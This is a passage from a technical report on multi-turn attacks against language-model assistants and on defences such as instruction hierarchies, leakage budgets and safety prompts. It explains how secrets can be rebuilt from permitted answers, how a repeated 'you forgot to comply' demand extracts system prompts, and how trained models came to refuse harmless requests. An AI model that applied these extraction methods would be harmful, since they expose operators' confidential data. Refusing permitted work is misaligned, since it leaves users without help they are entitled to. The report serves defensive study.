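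The choice of judge mattered about as much. For the same first tries against the DeepSeek model, the success rate was 83.3% when judged by a second model, Llama Guard. Human raters agreed with Llama Guard 77.2% of the time and with the first judge only 13.4% of the time. But Llama Guard flagged 60% of the replies that the raters considered harmless. If a study used one of these judges for single-turn attacks and the other for conversations, the change of judge could create or hide a difference between the two kinds of attack.

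### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would give the same attacking model the same goals and the same number of messages, say ten, under three conditions. In the first, the attacker writes one message and sends it ten times, each time in a new conversation. In the second, it reads each reply and writes a new message, but sends each message in a new conversation, where it can paste in any earlier text. In the third, it sends all ten messages in one conversation.

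The difference between the first two conditions would measure the value of feedback, and the difference between the second and third would measure what a real conversation adds for an attacker who already has feedback and can show the model any text. The attacker needs to be able to paste in earlier text because otherwise the second condition would lack information that the third has, as it did in the test by Kumarappan and Mujoo.

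The same judge would have to assess everything the attacker obtained over the ten replies, without knowing which condition produced them. Some of the goals could be secrets planted in a system prompt, such as the travel company's discount code, so that a program can check whether the model revealed them. The researchers would also need to record the turn on which each attack succeeded and report results separately for each model and technique, because averages can hide large differences, as with the forged receipts in *APort Vault* and the GPT and Gemini models.

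The experiment would need about 1,500 goals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 8% and 11%. For each model, that is 15,000 messages per condition, fewer than the 20,060 requests Cisco would need for its retry test.

The result would affect how the travel company spends its money. If attackers did no better in one long conversation than in ten new ones, the company should focus on limiting each customer's attempts and recognising when several accounts belong to the same person. If they did clearly better, it should also choose a model whose developer has trained and tested it on long conversations, because an attacker might need only one conversation to succeed.

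## Restricted information assembled from permitted answers

A limit on messages protects the travel company's discount code only if the company knows how much the permitted replies can reveal together. It can't learn this by checking each reply separately. Researchers met the same problem in the 1970s with databases that publish statistics about confidential records. Denning and Schlorer write in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even innocuous statistics contain traces of the data behind them, and that someone who correlates enough of these statistics can work out facts about an individual.

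### Trackers in statistical databases

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department, while keeping individual records confidential. It can refuse questions about very small groups, since the total for a group of one is that person's salary. It also has to refuse questions about very large groups, or someone could work out one person's salary by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

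*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small or very large groups almost always fails to protect individual data. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database refuses questions about groups of fewer than two or more than ten. The questioner knows that an employee called Dodd is a female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The database won't give the total salary for female computer science professors, because Dodd is the only one. It will give the total for all five women, $90,000, and for the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

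The description of the four other women is called a tracker. It works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for any group. If the smallest permitted group has k members and the database has n records, a general tracker T is any group with between 2k and n − 2k members. The total q(C) for a forbidden small group C is then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The first two totals together count everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the last two leaves the total for C. With the college's seven men as the tracker, the four totals are $119,000, $90,000, $104,000 and $90,000, which again gives $15,000 for Dodd. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is usually easy to find. Severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect the records.

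Every answer in these examples complies with the rule. The questioner does the subtraction outside the system, so a program that checks each question but keeps no record of it cannot detect the breach. *Secure Databases* (1979) concluded that access controls with no record of the information already given out are unsuited to the problem. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, call the missing safeguard inference control and distinguish it from access control, which regulates who may read which data.

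### Reconstruction from inexact answers

A database could instead give slightly inaccurate answers. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied this with a simple model. Each person's record is a single bit, say 1 if they have a certain illness and 0 if they don't. An attacker chooses sets of people and asks how many in each set have a 1. Dinur and Nissim showed that the attacker can reconstruct most of the database from the answers if the errors are too small.

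Small errors in the answers don't protect the records. Suppose every answer is within E of the truth, and the attacker finds a set of guesses that also fits every answer to within E. For the group of people who have a 1 but whom the attacker guessed as 0, the true count is the size of the group and the guessed count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to people who have a 0 but were guessed as 1, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 10, at least 960 guesses are right.

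That version of the attack needs an answer for every possible group, and there are far too many groups for that to be feasible. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker can succeed with far fewer answers, and an article in ACM Queue notes that a surprisingly small number of random questions can be enough.

According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy. A system is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. It does this by adding random noise. If the system gives k answers, each with fresh noise, the factors multiply, so the limit for the whole series is e^(kε) (the composition rule). With ε = 0.1, one answer can shift the odds about a person by at most 11%, but 50 answers could shift them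 by a factor of up to 148. An operator can therefore set a total privacy budget and stop answering when it is used up.

### How leakage adds up

A similar budget applies to the discount code. Leakage is the amount by which a reply reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret, and the usual unit is the bit. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, the uncertainty about the code S is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The leakage from replies R₁ to Rₖ is

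I(S; R₁, …, Rₖ) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁) + … + I(S; Rₖ | R₁, …, Rₖ₋₁)

Here I is the information that the replies give about S, and the vertical bar again means "given". This is the chain rule of mutual information, which *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses in a related proof. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies the same rule to a series of replies from a model. If each reply leaks at most ε bits given the earlier ones, k replies leak at most kε bits. (This ε measures bits, unlike the one in differential privacy.) An attacker then needs at least 13.3/ε replies to be certain of the code, which is 266 replies when ε is 0.05.

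A truthful yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit on average. Thirteen answers can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, but 14 can distinguish 16,384, so 14 are enough if each question splits the remaining codes roughly in half. Asking whether any digit repeats is a nearly perfect first question, because 5,040 of the 10,000 codes have no repeated digit.

Asking whether the code is somebody's birth year usually reveals much less. If 60 codes are plausible birth years, the answer leaks 0.05 bits on average, because it is nearly always no. But a yes leaves only 60 candidates. A limit on average leakage therefore doesn't rule out an occasional large loss. And if staff tend to choose birth years, the codes are not equally likely, and the company had fewer than 13.3 bits of protection from the start.

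Five yes-or-no answers can form only 32 different patterns, and the attacker has one best guess for each pattern. At most 32 of the 10,000 codes can therefore be guessed correctly, so five answers raise the chance that a single guess succeeds from 0.01% to at most 0.32%, whatever the questions. However, if the company's checkout page accepts unlimited tries, a program can try all of the roughly 313 codes left after five well-chosen questions.

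Every term in the sum after the first depends on the earlier replies, so a stricter check on each reply on its own doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant gives a customer a random four-digit number. Later it adds that number to the discount code and gives the last four digits of the result. Each number alone is equally likely to be any four-digit value, whatever the code is, so a checker that saw only the latest reply would correctly measure zero leakage both times. But a customer who has both numbers can recover the code by subtracting the first from the second, modulo 10,000.

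Filters for prompt extraction have a milder version of this weakness. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that scores each query separately. The detector catches naive attempts efficiently but has limitations against adaptive multi-turn attacks.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that, across seven models, the number of queries an attack needed was roughly inversely proportional to the number of bits leaked per query. Letting attackers see the model's reasoning or its numerical scores for possible next tokens added about half a bit per query and cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens, a ten- to hundredfold reduction. If the inverse relationship holds exactly, the models leaked only about 0.005 to 0.06 bits per query without that access, which would be hard to notice in any single reply.

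### When a refusal is an answer

A refusal leaks information if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. If the travel assistant says no to wrong guesses but declines to discuss the right one, the attacker learns as much from the refusal as from a yes. The assistant can avoid this by declining to comment on any guess. In the college database, a refusal to count a group reveals that it has fewer than two members or more than ten.

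A model that refuses every direct request for a secret number can still leak it by avoiding that number in its other output. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless output, such as lists of random numbers, and trained a small model to infer the secret from it. In the best case for the attacker, this recovered all four digits of a secret 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, it did no better than chance.

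Fairoze and colleagues think that models leak the secret number because they avoid it, which distorts the other numbers they write. In support of this, Opus 4.6 leaked more when they told it more forcefully to keep the secret. The share of digits recovered rose from 5%, no better than guessing, with a terse instruction to 64% with a long one. Models that avoided the secret more also tended to leak more, although this pattern mostly reflects the gap between the two resistant models and the rest.

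The travel company's risk from this attack is probably smaller. Open-ended and multi-turn requests leaked almost nothing, and an assistant that discusses only holidays has little need to produce lists of random numbers. The attacker also needs to know the secret's length and to practise on the same model with invented secrets.

### Forbidden content made from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, extended the argument from secrets to forbidden content. They consider a filter that releases any text on a permitted list and replaces everything else with a harmless message. Their argument that such a filter can't keep forbidden content from a determined user has four premises:

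- Any complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that are mostly ordinary when considered separately.
- The filter has to permit many of those parts, because a model that couldn't produce them would be of little use to anyone.
- The user can request each part in a separate conversation, so the filter never sees them together.
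- The user knows the structure and can join the parts.

If all four hold, the user gets the forbidden text even though the filter worked correctly every time. The paper also describes an extreme case in which the filter permits only two replies. The user has the model treat one reply as 0 and the other as 1, and collects the forbidden text one bit at a time. By this argument, only a filter that permits a single reply is completely safe.

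The yes-or-no calculation is the extreme case, and it needs a very cooperative model. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model will encode forbidden text and that the filter is the only defence. A model that refused to do the encoding would stop the attack, although the filter alone could not. The premise about separate conversations is also weaker if the provider examines a user's whole history, as a conversation monitor does. Glukhov and colleagues didn't analyse such monitors in detail, but they expected the basic problem to remain.

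Their follow-up proposes a way to measure the danger. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start from the premise that harm depends on what the attacker learns, whether or not any single reply is forbidden. What the attacker learns depends in turn on what they already believed. And only growing confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question should count, since an attacker who becomes sure of a wrong answer is no more dangerous. If p is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before the conversation and p′ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

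p′ × log(p′ / p)

Multiplying by p′ distinguishes cases that the ratio alone would treat as equal. An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% gains 2.9 bits on this measure. One whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% gains only 0.03 bits, although both are nine times as confident as before.

The researchers tested the measure with multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A small attacking model split each question into innocuous ones, sent them to a larger model behind input and output filters, and combined the answers. On biology questions, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The filters also flagged splitting less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, splitting leaked 0.48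 and the jailbreak 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Some of splitting's advantage may have come from working through a problem in steps, which the attacking model could have done without the larger model.

They also proved a limit on leakage over several replies. If each reply alone leaks at most ε, and the system doesn't adapt to earlier replies, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. That term covers cases like the random number and the sum, where each reply alone leaks nothing.

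### Objections to treating knowledge as a secret

Knowledge of how to make a nerve agent has no list of possible values, unlike a four-digit code, so nobody can say how many bits it contains or when an attacker has all of it. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by offering a few fixed answers, but someone who picks the right one may still be unable to do the laboratory work. The limit of kε is therefore exact for the code but only a loose analogy for most dangerous knowledge.

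Much of that knowledge is also public. The 2024 measure partly accounts for this, because an attacker who is already sure of the answer gains nothing. But its baseline is what the attacker knows, which may be much less than they could look up. A model that supplies facts found in any library can therefore score as high as one that supplies information available nowhere else. It would be fairer to compare the attacker with an equally skilled person using a search engine.

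An attacker must also know what to ask and how to combine the answers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. A model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but an attacker must already know a forbidden document to arrange the letters into it. Splitting a forbidden request into permitted questions is easiest for experts, who need the least help. This is a good reason to doubt that novices can assemble anything very dangerous from innocent answers. The reason is weaker when a model can also supply the plan, or when software splits the task and joins the answers, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported.

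None of these objections applies to the travel company, because its code is secret and doesn't change, and an attacker can combine the answers by ruling out candidates.

### Asking twice for the system prompt

An attacker often doesn't need to be this patient, because many models have revealed their system prompt on demand. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models that have since been replaced. Each model answered questions about news, finance, law or medicine, using a prompt that contained instructions and two short documents. The attacker asked an ordinary question and added a demand for the prompt. In the next turn, the attacker repeated the demand, claiming that the model had forgotten to comply.

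The attack success rate rose from 17.7% at the first turn to 86.2% at the second, and for GPT-4 it rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. A program counted a reply as a leak if it reproduced most of the instructions or documents. In a sample checked by hand, 64% of the leaks the program counted at the first turn and 96% of those at the second were real, so the true increase may have been larger.

A smaller test shows that the second turn alone doesn't explain the increase, because both the earlier demand and the accusation of forgetting helped. The second message succeeded 86.5% of the time after an earlier demand and 57.5% of the time after an ordinary question. When the attacker repeated a demand without the accusation, the rate was 47.2%. That is still much higher than the opening demand's 17.3%, but the opening demand was attached to another question, while the repetition stood alone.

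Seven defences together cut the second-turn rate to 5.3% for the closed models, but only to 59.8% for the open ones.

More recent models still leak secrets from their system prompts. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, placed a random 16-character string in the system prompts of 363 models, with strict instructions never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the string from 296 of the 346 models that could be tested (86%), mostly with single-turn attempts. *Just Ask* (2026) likewise found that most of the 41 models it examined disclosed their system prompts in one turn, while the best-protected ones took several.

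Serpa and colleagues counted a model as leaking after a single success, so their figure does not measure how often attacks succeed. Many of the models were small or specialised. Only replies containing the exact string counted as leaks, so a model that gave away the string one character at a time would have passed. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that the travel company's code is safe from a series of smaller questions.

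### Limiting leakage by design

Some defences work without anyone having to recognise an attack. The company can limit the number of replies, but this only helps if it also limits what each reply can reveal, because a single free-text reply could contain the whole code. If the assistant could answer questions about discounts only with one of eight prepared texts, each reply would leak at most three bits, and after two replies the attacker's best guess would have at most a 0.64% chance of being right. The limit on replies has to apply across all of the attacker's accounts, since three accounts with five yes-or-no answers each would provide 15 answers, and only 14 are needed. Changing the code regularly also helps, because it makes what the attacker has learned about the old code useless.

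The company can also make refusals independent of the secret. A separate program that doesn't have the code could decline every question about it, based only on the topic. The refusals would then reveal nothing, but the main model would still have the code in its input, so its other replies could still leak it. Fairoze and colleagues say that preventing this would require the model to produce nearly the same distribution of replies whatever the secret was. They consider this feasible for a small set of possible secrets, such as short numbers, but don't know how to train a model to do it for secrets in ordinary language.

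Glukhov and colleagues proposed in 2024 to withhold replies at random, which guarantees a limit on leakage but makes the model much less useful. Suppose a reply could leak up to one bit and the company wants to allow 100 replies with a total leakage of no more than five bits. That allows 0.05 bits per reply, so the company would have to replace 95% of replies with a blank, for honest customers as well as attackers.

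Withholding the code from the model is much easier. Serpa and colleagues, and the OWASP guidance they cite, recommend keeping secrets out of system prompts. The travel company could store the code in its checkout system and tell the assistant only that staff get a discount after logging in. The assistant's replies would then reveal nothing about the code, however many questions an attacker asked. The checkout would still need a limit on wrong codes, because five random guesses have a 0.05% chance of success.

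Some tasks require confidential data. For example, an assistant can't change a customer's booking without seeing it. The company's software can check who has logged in and give the model only that customer's booking, so the model has nobody else's details to reveal.

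## Instruction hierarchies

If the travel company leaves the discount code in the system prompt, the code is safe only while the model puts the company's rule above whatever a customer types. Developers try to ensure this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. This ranking is the model's main protection against single-message overrides, but it offers much less protection against a series of questions that break no rule.

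### The ranking rule

A model that keeps to the ranking follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, express this as a procedure that narrows down the replies a model may give. It begins with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the sources in order: OpenAI's system message, the operator, the user and finally the tools. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from source i, then

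Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they share none

where ∩ means the replies that belong to both sets. An instruction that fits with everything above it narrows the choice further, and one that doesn't fit drops out.

Suppose a customer tells the travel assistant that head office withdrew the secrecy rule this morning, and asks for the code. OpenAI's system message permits almost any reply about discounts, but the company's rule excludes every reply that contains the code. The customer's message doesn't change which replies are allowed, and none of those would satisfy the request, so the model should decline. If the customer instead asks for a cheap hotel in Rome and wants the answer in Spanish, many of the allowed replies would satisfy the request, and the model should give one of them.

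Taken literally, the formula gets two cases wrong. A customer who asked for the hotel and the code in one message would get neither, because no permitted reply satisfies the whole message. The formula also gives tools some authority, even though they rank lowest. If a hotel's web page tells assistants to recommend that hotel, the formula would allow that instruction, because a reply can both summarise the page and recommend the hotel.

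OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) avoids both problems. It has the model consider each instruction separately and gives tool output no authority of its own, so the model treats the instruction on the hotel's page only as information about the page.

### The rankings at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI ranks root rules highest, followed by system, developer (here the operator) and user instructions, and then guidelines. Under the October 2025 text, the model ignores an instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranked one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or seems to be a mistake. Message order therefore matters only within a level, so a customer's tenth message can cancel their first but not the system prompt.

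OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is reorganised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and that the section on the chain of command is updated. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Model Spec still the only source of root rules. The principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

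The counterpart for Claude models is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January. Anthropic distinguishes three "principals" whose wishes Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its service, and the end users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but the order is looser than OpenAI's, since Anthropic prefers overall judgement to fixed rules and keeps some protections for users that operators can't remove. Claude should treat instructions in a document or a search result as information, not as commands. In the travel company's case, both developers want the company's rule to override the customer's demand.

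### Training a model to follow the ranking

A published ranking has no effect until a model learns it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI described the first method for teaching one, with three levels: system messages, user messages and tool output. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, so their results are dated, but newer training follows the same idea.

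The training data had to include instructions that agree with each other, or the model would have learned to ignore users. A language model generated these examples by writing requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splitting them up. The system message might then contain "write a poem", and the user messages "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message.

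For conflicting instructions, the model was trained to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If the system message asks for a translation and the user's text contains an order, the correct reply is a translation of the order. If ignoring the instruction leaves the model with nothing to do, as when a user tells it to become a chatbot without rules, the correct reply is a refusal.

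The researchers also trained an attacking model to insert instructions into web search results, and rewarded it when it misled the target model. They then trained the target to give the answer it had given before the insertion. The target also learned to refuse explicit requests for its system message or for private details in it, but to answer basic questions about the message, such as whether the assistant can use a web browser.

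The training raised robustness by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. It also raised robustness by up to 34% against attacks that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords. However, the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed the tests of these refusals to be difficult, and they expected little effect on ordinary use.

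They also compared this training with only describing the ranking in the system message, and the description worked much less well. An operator therefore can't make up for poor training by adding a paragraph about whose instructions come first.

### Reserved tokens and preference training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) took a stricter approach for applications that process text for a user, such as summarisers. The application places trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate sections, marks each section with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge a marker. The researchers trained the model on examples in which an instruction was hidden in the data section and the correct reply ignored it. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model trained this way ignores every instruction in the data, whereas theirs follows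 lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. The stricter rule suits a summariser but not a chat assistant, which has to follow instructions from its customers.

*SecAlign*, by some of the same researchers, keeps the separate sections but changes the training. Each training example has two replies, one that follows the trusted instruction and one that follows the injected instruction. Preference training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second, so the model learns which reply to avoid as well as which to give.

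Deleting forged markers guarantees that only the application can write a marker, but the model may still not rely on the markers. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence the model more than its markers do. Neither StruQ nor MetaSecAlign, a later model trained with SecAlign's method, withstood the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

### How well models keep to the ranking

Language models handled conflicting instructions poorly in two benchmarks. *IHEval* (2025) has 3,538 examples across nine tasks, in which instructions from different sources either agree or conflict. Every model did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave six models pairs of simple incompatible demands, for instance about the format of a reply, and found that putting one of them in the system prompt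 didn't reliably give it priority. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the system and user roles did, which could help attackers who claim to be from a company's head office. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies.

Guo and colleagues published the most detailed results of 2026. They trained GPT-5 Mini on tasks that each had a rule from a high-ranking source, a hostile message from a lower-ranking one, and a short program to check whether the reply obeyed the rule. An attacking model wrote the hostile messages during training and revised them after seeing how GPT-5 Mini responded. The tasks were otherwise easy, so that failures would come from prioritizing the wrong instruction rather than from a lack of ability. The table gives the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction or resisted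 the injection.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user, multi-turn | 84% | 95% |
| Operator against user, multi-turn | 83% | 95% |
| System against operator, multi-turn | 86% | 86% |
| Tensor Trust, operator against user | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

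Most of these tests use fixed messages, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts, with a bounty for success. Training made these adaptive attacks less successful but did not stop them. Participants got the original model to break its rule on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33 against the original). Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

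The training made GPT-5 Mini's chat responses slightly worse. In comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5 Mini gave the better answer in 66% of chats, down from 71%, and a score for how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The lack of improvement on conflicts between OpenAI's system message and the operator suggests that a model doesn't learn every pair of levels equally well. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) aims to train a model to follow a hierarchy of five levels. It reports that no earlier published method went beyond three or four levels, tested every pair of levels, or penalised serious violations more than minor ones during training.

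OpenAI also measures how often its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, and reports 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures also cover personality and tone, so they don't specifically show how well the models follow the instruction hierarchy, although OpenAI says its models now follow the chain of command better.

### Why a permitted question is different

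An override works by getting the model to follow a lower-ranked message instead of a higher-ranked rule. The instruction hierarchy determines which of the two the model should follow, so a model that always followed the hierarchy would resist every override, however the attacker worded it.

An instruction hierarchy assumes that the model knows who is speaking and recognises when instructions conflict. If the model mistakes a message for the operator's, it gives that message the operator's rank. If the company's prompt allows staff to have the code, a false claim to be staff doesn't conflict with any rule. Apart from these cases, ranking instructions is the right kind of defence against an override, and the remaining difficulty is getting models to follow the ranking reliably.

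Now suppose the customer asks whether any digit in the code repeats. The company's rule forbids revealing the code, and a reply that no digit repeats doesn't contain it. Under the formula, the model should choose a reply that satisfies the customer and that the company permits, so a model that follows the ranking perfectly has to answer. It has to answer the next questions too, until the attacker can work out the code. The danger comes from what the answers reveal together, which the ranking doesn't cover because it ranks only instructions.

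One can object that the question does conflict with the rule, because the company obviously doesn't want customers to work out the code. The Model Spec supports this reading, since it has the model ignore an instruction that conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranked one. The objection holds for questions that plainly ask for part of the code, such as whether the first digit is a seven, and a good model should refuse those.

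It is less convincing about questions whose contribution is small or indirect. Asking whether new employees find the code easy to remember sounds like small talk, and the answer may reveal almost nothing until the attacker combines it with other answers. Within one conversation, the model could in principle keep track of what it has revealed, because its earlier replies are in its input, but it can't if the attacker spreads the questions over several conversations. To catch the pattern, the model has to judge what the company's rule covers, and the ranking matters only once the model has decided that there is a conflict.

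Current training and tests give models little practice at this judgement. In the work by Guo and colleagues, the program grades a reply to one hostile message at a time. Two task types, partial-password and partial-pin, appear to involve pieces of a secret, but the reward still doesn't depend on what a series of replies reveals. In another of their tests, the system prompt or the operator's message contains the answer to a maths problem and the user tries to extract it. The trained model passed 99% of the time, but the test doesn't count hints as failures. That is reasonable for a tutor, who is supposed to give hints. But a model protecting the discount code could pass the same test while its hints revealed everything an attacker needs.

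Wallace and colleagues' training leaves more room for refusal, because they count even instructions unrelated to the operator's purpose as conflicting. Their example is a car sales assistant asked to explain a physics equation. Under that definition, a travel assistant could refuse a question about the digits in a staff code because it is unrelated to booking a holiday. The formula from *IH-Challenge* would allow that refusal only if the company had told the assistant to stick to holidays.

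### Forbidding the whole subject

The company could try to create the missing conflict by forbidding any discussion of the staff code in the system prompt. Every question about birth years and repeated digits would then break the rule, and the ranking would apply again.

For the travel company this is a good answer, since customers have almost no legitimate reason to ask about the code's digits. How many honest messages the assistant refuses depends on how broadly the company defines the banned subject. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 honest messages a day, of which two concern the code itself, 40 concern the staff discount in general (who qualifies, how to log in) and 500 concern discounts or codes of any kind. Banning the first group turns away 0.02% of honest messages, the second 0.4%, and the third 5%. A company worried about indirect questions will be tempted to choose a wider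 ban, and even under a narrow ban a model will probably refuse some messages that only resemble the forbidden ones.

Guo and colleagues measured how this tendency develops in training. Some of their tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score on harmless tasks from 95.0% to 83.1% and the helpfulness score in safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model that treats every mention of a password as an attack can therefore become slightly more robust but much less useful.

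This experiment tested a change to the model's training, not to an operator's rules, so its results don't predict how much a particular ban would worsen the model's handling of harmless requests. They show why a high robustness score should be reported alongside a measure of how the model handles those requests.

A ban also can't stop a leak through replies on other subjects, such as the lists of random numbers that Fairoze and colleagues requested.

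Dangerous knowledge is a much wider subject than an operator's secret. A developer that wanted to prevent anyone from assembling instructions for an explosive out of harmless answers would have to forbid large parts of chemistry, which would hurt students, teachers and engineers. Even if the rule against bomb recipes outranks every other instruction, a question about how to store fertiliser safely doesn't conflict with it. Forbidding the whole subject is therefore usually practical for an operator with one small secret, but usually not for a developer whose model answers questions about everything.

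### A safety prompt against single-turn and multi-turn attacks

A multi-turn attack that relies on build-up ends in a conflict, because the attacker's last request is for something that a higher-ranked rule forbids. The ranking still applies, but the model may no longer follow it by then.

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They added a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and measured how much it reduced the success of four attacks. Best-of-N sends random variations of one message, with 75 tries in this test. PAIR uses a language model to improve a single message after each failure. ActorAttack and Crescendo are multi-turn. The last column shows the effect of a constitutional adapter, a small add-on to the model, averaged over three training runs.

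| Attack | Success with no defence | Reduction from the safety prompt | Reduction from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-75 | 76.1% | 60.5 points | 63.1 points |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 18.1 points | 41.2 points |
| ActorAttack | 95.0% | 4.9 points | 36.2 points |
| Crescendo | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 23.9 points |

The safety prompt cut Best-of-75's successes by about four-fifths, but Crescendo still succeeded about 96% of the time. The number of attempts can't explain the difference, since Best-of-75 gave the attacker 75 of them. The result is discouraging for anyone relying on a system prompt to stop a persistent attacker.

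However, the contrast between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is less clear than it appears from these figures. The multi-turn attacks almost always worked on the undefended model, and a modest defence barely lowers a success rate that high. Odds (successes divided by failures) allow a fairer comparison. The safety prompt roughly halved the odds of success for both PAIR and ActorAttack, but cut them about 17-fold for Best-of-75. PAIR uses single messages but revises them after failed attempts. By this measure, the prompt worked much better against random variations than against attacks that adapt, and the number of turns may have mattered less.

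Another possible cause is the distance between the rule and the attack. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a single-turn attack. The benefit of the prompt shrank as the text grew, until the model did worse with the prompt than without it. Ordinary customer conversations are far shorter (the travel assistant's tenth request was about 2,000 tokens), so distance alone probably explains little of what happens in them.

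The adapter is a small set of extra parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one version on invented conversations and stories that illustrate the values in Anthropic's constitution, trained another on similar material without those values, and used the difference between the two. The adapter acts on every token rather than from one place at the start of the conversation, which may be why it helped more against the multi-turn attacks. Crescendo still succeeded about three-quarters of the time. The adapter also lowered the model's score on a programming test by about 21 points, from 45.8%, and made it refuse more harmless questions. In three other small models, the effects were generally in the same direction but somewhat smaller and less consistent.

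These findings are from a 4-billion-parameter model with a rule added to its prompt, and large models with extensive training on the ranking may do better. The multi-turn results from Guo and colleagues suggest this, since training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between operator and user from 83% to 95%. However, those conversations came from earlier attacks on older OpenAI models, so nobody was adapting them to the model under test. Each also contained a conflict for the model to find, unlike a conversation made up of harmless-looking questions about a discount code.

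## Input filters and conversation monitors

The travel company can also use separate systems to detect attacks. An input filter can stop a suspicious message before the main model acts on it. A conversation monitor, which evaluates the accumulated messages of a conversation, session or account, could in principle also detect a series of questions about birth years and repeated digits. Detection is difficult for both, largely because they have to find a few attacks among a very large number of ordinary messages.

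### How an input filter is built

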